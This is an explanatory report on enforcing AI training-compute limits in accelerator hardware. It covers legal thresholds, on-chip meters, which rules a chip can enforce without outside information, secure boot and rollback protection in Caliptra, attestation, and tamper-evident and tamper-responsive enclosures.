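# Which compute rules a single AI accelerator can enforce without outside information

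## AI chips, training thresholds and the idea of enforcement on the chip

An AI accelerator is a processor for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of the work of training and running AI models. The European Union and several US states now attach legal duties to models whose training took more than a given amount of this arithmetic, and they rely on developers to report the amount. Since 2024, engineers and policy researchers have been working on an alternative in which the accelerator itself checks its work against a rule and stops if the rule forbids it. Such a chip can enforce some rules using only its own measurements and data stored by its manufacturer. Other rules depend on facts that someone must send to the chip, and the thresholds now in law are hard to enforce without such facts.

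### From one chip to a training run

The hardware stores an AI model as a very large collection of numbers called weights. Running the model means multiplying tables of weights by tables of data. Training repeats this many times, and after each round it compares the output with a target and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each addition or multiplication counts as one operation, often written as FLOP. An accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 is fast because it does a great many operations in parallel on numbers held in fast memory beside its processor. An ordinary processor in the same server sends it instructions.

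No single accelerator could train a leading model in a useful time, so developers connect many of them. A server holds several accelerators joined by short, very fast links. Newer designs extend those links across a whole rack, as in Nvidia's NVL72, which connects 72 accelerators. Traffic between racks goes through network interface controllers, and a recent Nvidia model carries up to 800 gigabits per second, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). These links form the interconnect, and the chips that can work on one job through it form a cluster. During training, each chip handles a share of the data or of the model, and the chips keep exchanging intermediate results so that they all work on the same weights. The typical scale at the frontier is more than 100,000 H100s, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible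 AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

The total number of operations that went into a model is its training compute. A simple product gives an estimate:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is below 100% because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips. An H100's top speed is roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers in "dense" tables, where the chip does not skip zeros. At an assumed utilization of 40%, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19. Together they reach 10^25 operations in just under three days and 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

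The training time depends on the assumed utilization and number of chips. The same run takes 39 days at 30% utilization and 23 days at 50%. With 10,000 chips instead of 100,000, it takes more than nine months.

In those 29 days, each H100 performs 10^21 operations, one hundred-thousandth of the run's total. Alone, it would need about 7,900 years to reach 10^26. An H100 that spends the same 29 days training small, unrelated models at the same speed also performs 10^21 operations, so its operation count does not distinguish that work from training a frontier model.

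### The thresholds in law at the end of 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, which the provider must assess and reduce, as well as reporting serious incidents. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations brings documentation and copyright duties, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. The EU's AI Office can also decide to place a model trained with less than 10^25 operations in the upper tier. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or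 €15 million. The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

Three US states have set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies*. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025, and a March 2026 amendment aligned it with California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Some of these laws have criteria for the company as well as the model. New York's covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as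 Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* notes. Congress had passed no counterpart by July 2026, when Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) called the three state laws essentially a national framework.

The United States had a training threshold for about fifteen months. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report any system whose training took more than 10^26 operations. It also required reports on large clusters, which Ansari describes as those with more than 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. The 100,000 H100s in the example have a combined top speed of exactly 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the only rule in this group that described equipment.

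The surviving thresholds all describe a model or the company behind it. In the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, the version of the bill before final passage, a "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, and a "frontier developer" is a person who trains or starts to train one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that California's count includes later fine-tuning and other modifications as well as the initial training. The legal total is therefore counted per model, across all the hardware used. If a developer trains a model on one cluster and modifies it a year later on another, both amounts count towards 10^26, even though no chip took part in both.

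These laws also let companies train past the threshold, but a company above it must publish a safety framework and report incidents. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, as of May 2026, that three models had passed 10^26 operations and around fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. A chip that halted at 10^26 would enforce a stricter rule than any of these jurisdictions has adopted. Enforcing the actual law would require checking whether the developer had met its duties, which no sensor in the chip can detect.

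### From reporting to enforcement

Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has set up an independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies could do some of the checking within one country, but Petrie and Aarne argue that rival states may have no body they would all trust to look so deeply into their AI programs.

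Two American papers published in January 2024 explored hardware solutions. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the think tank CNAS examined whether policies could run directly on the chips they concern. It outlined a design with a hardened security module on every high-performance data center chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware and any required operating licence were valid and up to date. CNAS argued that this would not require secret monitoring and that much of the technology is already in commercial use. For example, iPhones block unauthorized applications, and Google remotely checks that its data center chips have not been compromised. CNAS also warned that commercial versions of these features do not normally withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

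In the other paper, Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation described "offline licensing", in which a chip needs a signed permission to keep working, and the "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data quickly only among themselves. They also noted that the H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, and that a licence could cap the number of operations.

Both papers still need an authority to issue the licences. The *flex HEGs memo* (July 2024), whose name stands for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, moved more of the judgment onto the device. It proposed an on-device compliance processor with two requirements: nobody should be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without new hardware. An interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and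 colleagues, 2024), followed in August, and a three-part study in April 2025. In the 2025 design, a small, auditable "guarantee processor" sits beside the accelerator inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It can read what goes into and out of the accelerator and, if its owners or regulators want it to, block work that breaks a rule.

The first part of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the original idea, conceived by David "davidad" Dalrymple, of a device that would apply internationally agreed rules entirely by itself. It would not need to report to any authority, and no authority would need to know its owner or location. Petrie and colleagues concluded that at least the first versions could not work this way. A chip cannot detect malicious intent, and engineers cannot yet define many safety properties of advanced models precisely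 enough for an automatic check. Nobody could reasonably trust an untried device to be free of flaws, so early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors need a register of who holds which chips. States might also see a binding international ruleset as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

These objections do not apply equally to every rule. A limit on quantities, such as a cap on operations, avoids the difficulty of judging intent, but it needs tamper-proof hardware as much as any other rule does. Petrie and colleagues still see an advantage in enforcement over after-the-fact checking, because it prevents violations instead of detecting and punishing them, and can do so without revealing the work being done. However, it also gives whoever sets the rules an easy way to exert considerable power over everyone who uses the chips.

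Ansari says on-chip metering of operations still needs research and development. Ansari repeats an estimate that this would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years, and that it would then take four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

### What information a rule can draw on

The proposals rely on several kinds of information, and an isolated chip would have only some of them. The table sorts these kinds by origin and applies each to a limit of 10^26 operations on one model.

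| Source | Examples | What it contributes to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Own measurements | Operations performed, memory contents, network traffic, power use | The operations of this one chip |
| Factory data | Keys, an identity number, built-in limits and lists | The figure 10^26, or a lower cap for each chip |
| Peer information | Authenticated messages from other chips under the same rules | The operations that those chips put into the same model |
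| Outside information | A licence, a new rule, a reply from a reference server | Permission to continue, or facts about work elsewhere |

A rule is local when its result depends only on the first two rows. Information is factory data if the manufacturer stores it on the chip before shipping, and outside information if it is sent to the chip later. A limit that arrives in an update two years after shipping is therefore outside information, even if the chip can then apply it without any further communication.

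Information from other chips falls in between, because it comes from outside the chip but no regulator or manufacturer has to send it. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that attach a signed "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording how many operations went into it. The next chip adds its own operations and passes on the new total, so a group of chips can calculate a total that none of them could measure alone. This total covers only chips that issue such receipts.

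In this literature, "offline" and "private" can each mean that a chip sends nothing out, which keeps its owner's work secret, or that it takes nothing in, which makes its decisions independent of any authority. A chip can have either property without the other. Under offline licensing, a chip need not report anything, but it stops when the licences stop coming. Conversely, a chip could apply a fixed factory rule for its whole life and still produce attestations, which are signed statements about its own state, for an auditor. Even Dalrymple's original device, which would have reported to nobody, would have accepted new rules from outside.

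The owner controls every cable to the chip, and so can also block anything sent to it. Petrie and colleagues conclude that an order to stop would not work as an off switch, but an expiring permission would, because blocking its renewal only makes the chip stop sooner. They suggest, for instance, that a guarantee processor might shut its accelerator down unless it receives a firmware update every three months.

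A designer must therefore decide what a chip does when no licence arrives. It can stop working, which lets the issuer of licences shut down any owner's chips, or it can fall back on rules that need no issuer. Petrie and colleagues call these fallback rules a "baseline ruleset" and give the example of a general permission to work in any cluster too small to be dangerous. They warn that nobody can reliably make owners install a correction, so a loophole in the baseline may stay open for as long as the chip works. The same problem applies to any rule meant to run without outside contact.

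## What a chip can measure, and how to tell whether a rule is local

A fallback rule that needs no licence issuer can use only the chip's factory data and the chip's own readings. Accelerators already produce many readings because engineers use them to find slow programs and failing hardware. The table below lists the main ones and what each does not show about a job. It builds on two tables, one from Petrie and Aarne and one that O'Gara and colleagues adapted from the RAND paper.

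| Signal | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | How long the chip has run, in beats of its own clock | Whether it was calculating or waiting |
| Arithmetic-unit use | How much arithmetic it did, and partly in which number format | What the numbers stood for |
| Memory contents | The weights, data and intermediate results held at one moment | Where they came from and where they will go |
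| Memory traffic | How fast those numbers move in and out of memory | Which numbers moved |
| Instructions received | The steps of the owner's program, in order | Why the owner wants them |
| Link traffic | How much data the chip exchanges with its neighbours | Which devices lie beyond the neighbours |
| Power | How hard the hardware is working | Whether the work is AI at all |
| Temperature | Roughly the same as power, with a delay | Whether the heat comes from work or from poor cooling |

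### How fine the readings are

According to O'Gara and colleagues, James Petrie argues that clock cycles are a good choice if a chip is to meter only one thing. They are easy to track, relatively hard to tamper with, and roughly proportional to the number of operations in training. But a cycle count gives only an upper limit on the number of operations. If an H100's clock runs at 1.8 billion cycles per second, its top speed of 10^15 operations per second is about 560,000 operations per cycle, but at 40% utilization it averages about 220,000.

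Counters on the arithmetic units come closer to the quantity that the laws use. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the documentation for its monitoring software, lists one for the tensor cores, which multiply matrices. It gives the fraction of cycles in which they were active, averaged over one second by default and a tenth of a second at minimum. Multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 × 10^12 operations, which an H100 at top speed finishes in about a millisecond, so even the shortest average covers some 90 such multiplications. Different patterns of work can also produce the same average. A reading of 20% can mean that a fifth of the chip's processing blocks worked all the time, or that all of them worked a fifth of the time. A meter built for enforcement could keep a running total instead.

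Memory contents are far more detailed, but they change quickly. Petrie and Aarne put an H100's memory traffic at about 3 terabytes per second, enough to replace the contents of an 80-gigabyte memory in under 30 milliseconds, so a snapshot reveals little about the rest of the day. A snapshot can help check a developer's claim about a model's architecture, but without such a claim, nothing in a stored number shows whether it is a weight, a pixel or an air pressure.

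The owner's program reaches the accelerator as a series of "kernels", small programs that each perform a step such as a matrix multiplication. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip may process ten kernels per second and that each can be described in a kilobyte. At that rate, a log of the 29-day run in the earlier example would take up 25 gigabytes per chip, which fits on one small drive. Their kernel rate may be too low. If every kernel were a one-millisecond multiplication, the log would take up more than two terabytes. Either way, a log of instructions is an accurate record of what the chip did only if the chip carried them out faithfully. To check this, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor could recompute randomly chosen portions of the results. It would need roughly 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip to repeat the work of one of that chip's 192 processing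 blocks.

NVIDIA's counters report bytes per second on the fast links between accelerators and on the slower link to the rest of the server. A one-second reading is the same whether a gigabyte was sent in one burst or spread evenly over the second. O'Gara and colleagues associate heavy traffic between accelerators with both distributed training and running a finished model across several chips, so traffic volume alone does not distinguish the two.

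A chip's built-in power readings are only approximate. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) compared the built-in readings of more than 70 Nvidia graphics processors with those of an external meter. The error was about 5%, or 35 watts on a 700-watt chip, whereas Nvidia's documentation lists 5 watts. On the A100 and H100, the sensor sampled only a quarter of the running time. Readings for one short program on an A100 ranged from 80 to 200 watts, depending on which part of the program the sensor sampled.

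Nvidia's software also reports a running total of energy used, in millijoules. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses that total because power averaged over a second is too coarse for short steps. Very short computations are hard to measure on AMD's chips too. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) describes earlier work on the MI300X in which researchers had to synchronize clocks and group runs by duration to measure kernels shorter than a millisecond.

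Even a perfect power meter would not identify AI training. Ansari notes that climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling can have similar power profiles, and found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

Temperature adds little to this. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists a counter for the time a chip spends slowed by heat, when its clock rate drops by half or more, but how often that happens depends partly on the cooling, which the owner controls. Temperature sensors are more useful for detecting attacks. Petrie and Aarne include sudden temperature changes among the signs of tampering that a secure enclosure could monitor for.

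### What an owner can falsify

Current chips do little to protect these readings from the owner, because the readings exist to help the owner. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset the performance counters. According to NVIDIA's documentation, an administrator can also pause collection, after which the software reports blanks. Ansari compares three designs for on-chip metering and judges reusing existing counters the weakest against an adversary, because firmware interfaces give access to them. O'Gara and colleagues therefore call for "secure meters", which would count the same things but allow a reset only in defined circumstances, such as when a licence is renewed.

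A sensor's position also matters. Petrie and Aarne say that power is hard to falsify without physical modifications, but on an unprotected board the modification is simple. Yang and colleagues took several graphics cards apart and found the current-sensing resistors on the circuit board, outside the processor. Overclockers bridge these resistors with a conductor so the card can draw more power than its limit allows. An add-on device that reads the accelerator's memory through the server's ordinary connections has a similar weakness, because the data pass through several components that a skilled owner could alter.

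Petrie and Aarne propose to address this by taking measurements inside the enclosure. The guarantee processor would sit on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator, so it could monitor the traffic without relying on the accelerator's internal workings. They also recommend comparing several signals, because an owner would have to falsify all of them consistently. If a chip drew 700 watts while its meter recorded hardly any arithmetic, the mismatch would reveal the falsification. With a 5% error in the power reading, smaller discrepancies could pass unnoticed.

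### Elapsed time and the date

A cycle counter counts the clock cycles a chip has run, not the time that has passed. It stops when the power is off and slows down when the chip does. At 1.8 billion cycles per second, the counter reaches 4.5 × 10^15 after 29 days of running. If the chip overheats and runs at half speed throughout, it needs 58 days to reach the same count.

To keep track of the date, a chip needs a real-time clock, a circuit that keeps running while everything else is off. The clock has to be set once, which the manufacturer can do at the factory, and it must never lose power after that. O'Gara and colleagues propose a battery inside the enclosure to keep it running through reboots, shipping and storage. The date is then local information, because the initial setting is factory data and the chip measures the time since. Ordinary drift hardly matters, since a quartz clock that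 errs by 20 parts per million is off by about ten minutes after a year.

Sabotage is the greater concern, because an owner could try to speed up or slow down the clock by changing its surroundings or disturbing its power supply. O'Gara and colleagues suggest continuously correcting the clock for temperature and pressure, and perhaps deleting the chip's keys if the sensors report abnormal readings. The *flex HEGs memo* also includes the clock in its tamper detection.

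If the battery runs out, the chip loses the date. When power returns, it cannot tell whether an hour or five years have passed. A saved timestamp gives the earliest possible date, but only a message from outside can supply the correct one. A rule such as "stop on 1 January 2032" therefore depends on the battery, as does any limit on work per month, but a limit on total cycles does not. A clock also lets licences expire, which O'Gara and colleagues note keeps owners from stockpiling them and using them all at once.

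### A test for local rules

The lost date is an example of a general limit. If two situations leave a chip with the same factory data and the same complete record of measurements, the chip must act the same way in both. If a rule permits one situation and forbids the other, the chip cannot enforce that rule by itself, so the rule is not local.

In symbols, let *m* be everything the chip has measured since it left the factory, *f* its factory data and *D* the procedure that turns them into a verdict:

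verdict = D(m, f)

If situations A and B have the same *m* and the same *f*, then D gives the same verdict for both. A chip that stops work at random would still stop with the same probability in both, so randomness does not help it tell A from B.

A single such pair shows that a rule is not local, even if the pair is not typical. Permitted and forbidden work may usually look different, and software that classifies workloads uses this difference, but an owner who wants to break a rule can choose the unusual case. To show that a rule is local, a designer has to write the verdict as a calculation from *m* and *f*. The test assumes that every sensor works and that nobody has tampered with the chip, so a stronger enclosure cannot make a failing rule pass, though a rule that passes may still need one.

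A cap on clock cycles is a local rule. The manufacturer writes a limit *N* into the chip, and a secure meter keeps the cycle count *c*, even through power cuts. The chip works while *c* is below *N* and then stops. The decision depends only on one measurement and one number set at the factory, so it is the same for every owner and every kind of work. With *N* set to 4.5 × 10^15, the chip stops after 29 days of running at its full clock rate, whether the owner uses those days in one month or over ten years.

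A rule that permits drug research but forbids designing poisons is not local. Two laboratories could download the same public language model and use it to turn the same published chemistry papers into lists of numbers for later searches. One laboratory then looks for medicines and the other for toxins, both on other machines. During the first step, the chip multiplies the same tables of numbers in the same order for both laboratories. Its cycle count, memory contents, instructions and link traffic all match, and its power use and temperature can match too. The factory data are also the same, since the manufacturer could have sold the same chip to either laboratory. To enforce the rule, the chip would have to work for one laboratory and refuse the other, with no information to distinguish them.

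The chip could ask its owner to state the purpose of the work, which would add an entry to its record, but the second laboratory can enter the same statement as the first. A regulator's signature on a truthful statement would let the chip tell the two cases apart, but that signature is outside information.

Rules about training totals have the same problem when compliance depends on what other chips have done. Petrie and Aarne write that each accelerator in isolation "may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications".

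Some rules are unenforceable only because the chip lacks a sensor. A chip with only a cycle counter cannot enforce a cap on operations, because a busy month and an idle month at the same clock rate produce the same count. Adding an operation meter fixes this. But no additional sensor on the chip could distinguish the two laboratories, because they differ only in what happens off the chip.

Petrie and colleagues distinguish "rules", which prevent a device from running certain workloads, from "discretionary enforcement", which requires an authority's approval. The locality test is stricter than this distinction, because a rule in their sense may still depend on receipts from other chips.

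### Substitute rules and their cost

If a chip cannot distinguish a forbidden situation from a permitted one, it can still prevent the violation by refusing both. This substitute rule is local but stricter than the original. To construct it, a designer identifies every record that a forbidden situation could produce. The chip stops when it has one of those records and otherwise continues. No local rule that prevents every violation can permit more than this one.

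The cost of a substitute is the permitted work that it blocks, which can also be expressed as a share:

cost = permitted work blocked ÷ all permitted work

To guarantee a limit of 10^21 operations on a chip that has only a cycle counter, the designer has to assume the chip always works at its fastest. Petrie and Aarne give an H100's speed on 8-bit integers as 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, or about 1.1 million per cycle at the assumed clock rate. The chip must then stop after about 9 × 10^14 cycles, which it reaches in less than six days. An owner who trains with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilization has done only 2 × 10^20 operations by then, so if that owner wanted to use the full 10^21, the cycle limit blocks 80% of the permitted work. An owner who runs 8-bit arithmetic at top speed loses almost nothing. The share of permitted work that the cycle limit blocks therefore depends on what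 owners want to do as well as on the chip.

A chip also needs a substitute for its clock when the clock battery dies. If it has permission to work until a certain date, it must then treat that permission as expired. The owner loses whatever work the chip could still have done before that date, but these losses stay small overall if batteries rarely fail.

Almost any matrix multiplication could be a step in a project forbidden by the rule about poisons, so a substitute that prevents every violation would have to stop nearly all AI work. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would regard a cost increase of 1–2% as a significant burden in typical cases, 5% where regulation requires it, and 20% with high-level support. These figures are for money rather than blocked work, but losing 80% or nearly 100% of permitted work is far beyond any of them. A substitute can block less permitted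 work if the forbidden work needs something that most permitted work does not, such as a very large number of connected chips.

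## Firmware integrity: the rule on which the others depend

Firmware is the low-level code that starts a device and controls its parts. A few lines of it could enforce the cap on clock cycles from the previous section, but an owner who can load different firmware can leave those lines out. The meter would still count correctly and the limit would still be in the chip's memory, but nothing would stop the chip when it reached the limit. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) makes this point about a licensing scheme based on clock cycles. The same problem applies to limits on operations or cluster size.

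A designer can avoid the problem by building the rule into circuits. Ansari describes one such proposal, which would spread 10,000 security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each across the chip. Together they would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Neither the owner nor the manufacturer can change a circuit by loading a file, so proposals that allow for new rules or corrections after delivery put the rule in firmware and restrict which firmware the chip will run.

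### Secure boot, step by step

The restriction uses digital signatures. The manufacturer holds a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. It computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the code changes, and signs the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the code, but only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature for different code.

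Caliptra, an open design for a security block inside data center chips, shows how a chip applies this. According to Microsoft, the company established the project in 2022 with AMD, Google and Nvidia. The specification from CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that hosts Caliptra, sets out the start-up checks, which in simplified form are:

1. When the power comes on, a small processor runs code from read-only memory. The manufacturer fixes this code when it makes the chip, and nobody can change it afterwards.
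2. The processor receives the firmware from outside the block, together with public keys and signatures.
3. It hashes the manufacturer's keys and compares the result with a hash stored in fuses, tiny links that the factory can burn but nobody can restore.
4. It checks that no fuse marks the chosen key as revoked.
5. It verifies the signature on the firmware's header, which leads to a list of hashes, one for each part of the code.
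6. It hashes each part and compares the result with the list.
7. It compares the firmware's security version with a minimum stored in fuses.

If a check fails, the firmware does not start. To save space, the fuses hold a hash of the public key instead of the key itself. One of the newer types of key takes 2,592 bytes, and its hash takes only 48.

Firmware that has passed then checks the next stage the same way, and so on up to the code that contains the rule. The owner's AI programs need no signature, and the chip runs them under whatever limits the firmware sets.

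By the test in the previous section, this is a local rule, because the verdict depends only on the code the chip is given, the key hash from the factory and the chip's own stored minimum. The rule works only if the factory has provisioned the chip. Until then, Caliptra skips the comparison in step 3 and would accept firmware signed with anyone's key. Caliptra also erases its secrets before the debugging port opens, which protects the data, but a chip that enforces a rule would also have to stop computing.

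### Rollback protection

Signatures do not expire by themselves, so if version 5 of the firmware has no cap and version 6 adds one, the owner could remove the cap by reloading version 5. The minimum version in step 7 prevents this, because once the minimum is 6, the chip refuses version 5. The chip stores the minimum as a row of fuses and raises it by burning another fuse, so the minimum can never fall.

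Caliptra's counters must allow for at least 64 steps. A manufacturer would use up 64 steps in just over five years if it raised the minimum every month, or in 16 years if it did so every quarter. CHIPS Alliance expects manufacturers to use the steps sparingly. Each release has a separate security version, which need not rise when the release only adds features. Cloud companies can therefore still go back to an earlier release if a new one causes trouble.

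Caliptra is meant to protect the chip's owner, and two of its features would need changing in a chip meant to restrain the owner. The first is a fuse that turns off rollback protection, for manufacturers that handle it elsewhere. The specification allows this fuse to be burned after delivery and leaves the chip's maker to decide who may burn it. The second is an option to require the owner's signature on firmware as well as the manufacturer's. This protects a cloud company from unwanted updates, but it would let a regulated owner block any correction.

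### What accelerators already have

Nvidia's H100 has the basic firmware checks. In a product brief quoted by Petrie, Nvidia lists code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation, and says that a security device checks the firmware before the accelerator can start. Petrie infers that a firmware update could add a usage limit to chips already sold, but it was unclear how much protected memory remained free for the limit's records.

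The accelerator chip also contains processors that could run such a rule. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each Nvidia chip has 10 to 40 small control cores. Some of them make up a system processor with access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. Code running there could read the chip's state directly, and an owner would find it hard to falsify signals that never leave the silicon. But the designs are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily confirm what the firmware does, and adding a rule would probably require the manufacturer's help.

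The H100 also supports confidential computing, which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines as protecting data while a computer is using them, as well as in storage and in transit. Sensitive work runs in an isolated environment that protects it even if someone has compromised the operating system, so a cloud customer can keep data secret from the cloud company. Petrie and Aarne note that the environment can help document which software ran inside it, but does not stop a developer from running other software outside it. In April 2025, Nvidia's version was an early release limited to a single server, and Nvidia did not claim that it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. O'Gara and colleagues add that existing environments are not designed for untrusted operators who have sole access to the hardware.

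Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend starting from Caliptra or OpenTitan for the guarantee processor. Both are open designs for a root of trust, the component on which all later checks depend. An open design lets parties that distrust the manufacturer look for backdoors. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips, or installing three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result.

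Caliptra is the more concrete option for data centers. It takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre, and Google, Microsoft and AMD have committed to using it in some of their chips. CHIPS Alliance says that version 2.1 supports signatures meant to withstand quantum computers, which matters for a chip that may have to rely on the same keys for years. According to slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025), the four founding companies settle major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. All four are American, so a rival state might prefer to make its own version of the design, which the open licence permits.

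### Enforcement and attestation

In secure boot, the chip itself either starts the firmware or does not, whereas attestation produces a message that has no effect unless someone checks it. Caliptra can be used for either. In "passive" mode, it verifies its own firmware but only records hashes of the rest of the chip's code, so only other components can block that code. In "subsystem" mode, it also controls whether that code may run.

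CHIPS Alliance gives an example with three firmware versions, in which A and C are good and B is known to be bad. An auditor wants to know whether a chip has run B since it was last switched on. Caliptra lets firmware change without a restart, so checking the current version is not enough. The chip therefore keeps a running hash. At each firmware change, it combines the hash of the new firmware with the stored value and stores the result. The sequence A, B, C produces a different value from A, C, and later firmware cannot erase B's effect on that value.

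The auditor sends the chip a random number so that the owner cannot replay an old answer. The chip returns the number and the running hash, signed with a key that certificates trace back to the manufacturer or owner. The auditor recalculates the hash from a log of the changes and looks for B in the log. The log needs no protection, because a false entry would produce a different hash.

The chip's reply doesn't show that B is bad. The auditor must already know that, and must know which certificates to trust. Another chip could do part of this job. Petrie and Aarne describe chips that hold a table of one another's public keys, so they can authenticate each other without contacting a server. But a table from the factory omits chips made later, and any list of acceptable firmware would be only as recent as its last update. Current industry work relies on an outside party. In its programme for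 an October 2026 summit, CHIPS Alliance describes a specification that would let "enrollment authorities" find and register each device's identity keys.

An owner can also block the message. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator should regularly send an "all OK" signal, but this also requires inspectors, who would investigate any accelerator that stops sending it.

### Faulty firmware and stolen keys

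"Run no firmware with a known flaw" is not a local rule, because nothing inside a chip changes when someone discovers a flaw in its firmware. Suppose a chip runs version 6, and a researcher publishes a way to switch off its cap. The code, the fuses and the signature are the same as before, so the chip still starts.

The problem is worse because owners choose which updates to install. Suppose version 5 is sound, version 6 has the flaw and version 7 repairs it. A chip whose minimum version is 5 accepts all three, so its owner can ignore version 7, or install version 6 after the flaw becomes public. Petrie concludes that owners could exploit a single faulty release indefinitely on chips last updated before it. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient if a chip only attests, because its report shows which rules it applies. They don't consider them sufficient if the chip has to enforce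 the new rules.

A stolen signing key causes a similar problem, because the thief's signatures are as valid as the manufacturer's. Rollback protection does not help, since the thief can give false firmware a high version number. Caliptra has fuses for revoking up to four manufacturer keys of the main type, but the order to burn one must come from outside, and the owner may block it. Petrie points out that an attacker might not need the key if they could persuade an employee of the manufacturer to add a backdoor before the company signs the code.

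Even without theft or insider betrayal, a signature shows only who approved the code and that nobody has changed it since. The manufacturer can still sign code containing a mistake it overlooked. Ansari cites repeated vulnerabilities in SGX, Intel's technology for isolated environments, as a warning. Engineers can reduce the risk with formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, which Nvidia appears to have used for some of its security logic. O'Gara and colleagues think that proving every component correct under all relevant conditions is probably infeasible, but that it is worthwhile for the most critical ones. The read-only start-up code is an obvious candidate because no update can replace it.

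A local substitute would be a fixed lifetime, after which the chip stops whether or not anyone has found a flaw. Circuits would have to enforce this limit, because an owner who could exploit the firmware might also disable an expiry date set there. A three-year limit on a chip that would otherwise be useful for five years blocks 40% of its permitted working time and still leaves up to three years to exploit a flaw. Ordinary replacement already has some of this effect. O'Gara and colleagues assume that accelerators last about three years and note that attackers must start again if each new generation fixes the flaws of the last. Licences that force updates would shorten the exposure further, but they need an issuer.

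### Tamper-evident and tamper-responsive enclosures

Physical attacks have defeated start-up checks on some commercial chips, so a chip in the hands of a determined owner also needs physical protection. An attack on a tamper-evident enclosure leaves marks that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply, but the enclosure does not stop the attack. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the attack and responds, for example by deleting keys or disabling the chip.

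Tamper evidence is simpler, since a tamper-evident enclosure would probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and cameras used to monitor nuclear material. Some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but they think it would be hard to tamper with a large share of a data center's accelerators unnoticed. A broken seal does not stop the chip from computing, so this approach protects the chip only if someone inspects it.

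A tamper-responsive enclosure can work without an inspector. Sensors might monitor a mesh of conductors in its walls and detect the change in electrical properties when someone cuts through. The enclosure could then delete the accelerator's keys, which protects secrets and prevents forged attestations but might leave the accelerator usable. To keep a rule in force, the enclosure must permanently disable the accelerator before the attacker can change the rule. The sensors need power at all times, including during shipping.

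A third design derives a secret key from the physical properties of the enclosure, so that damage destroys the key. It needs no battery, but deriving the key can take seconds, whereas active sensors respond in roughly milliseconds. The chip must depend on something that only the key can decrypt, such as its firmware. A single leaked copy of that firmware could unlock many chips.

Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for international agreements, as in nuclear inspections. Even a state with specialized laboratories could not plausibly alter thousands of chips one by one, and inspections or a chip register could reveal the attempt. This argument depends on inspectors or a register, so it doesn't apply to a chip that must enforce its rules alone.

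Existing tamper-responsive products protect small cryptographic devices. In April 2025, only four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under the American standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably compromise even the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. An accelerator's enclosure must also let out far more heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200.

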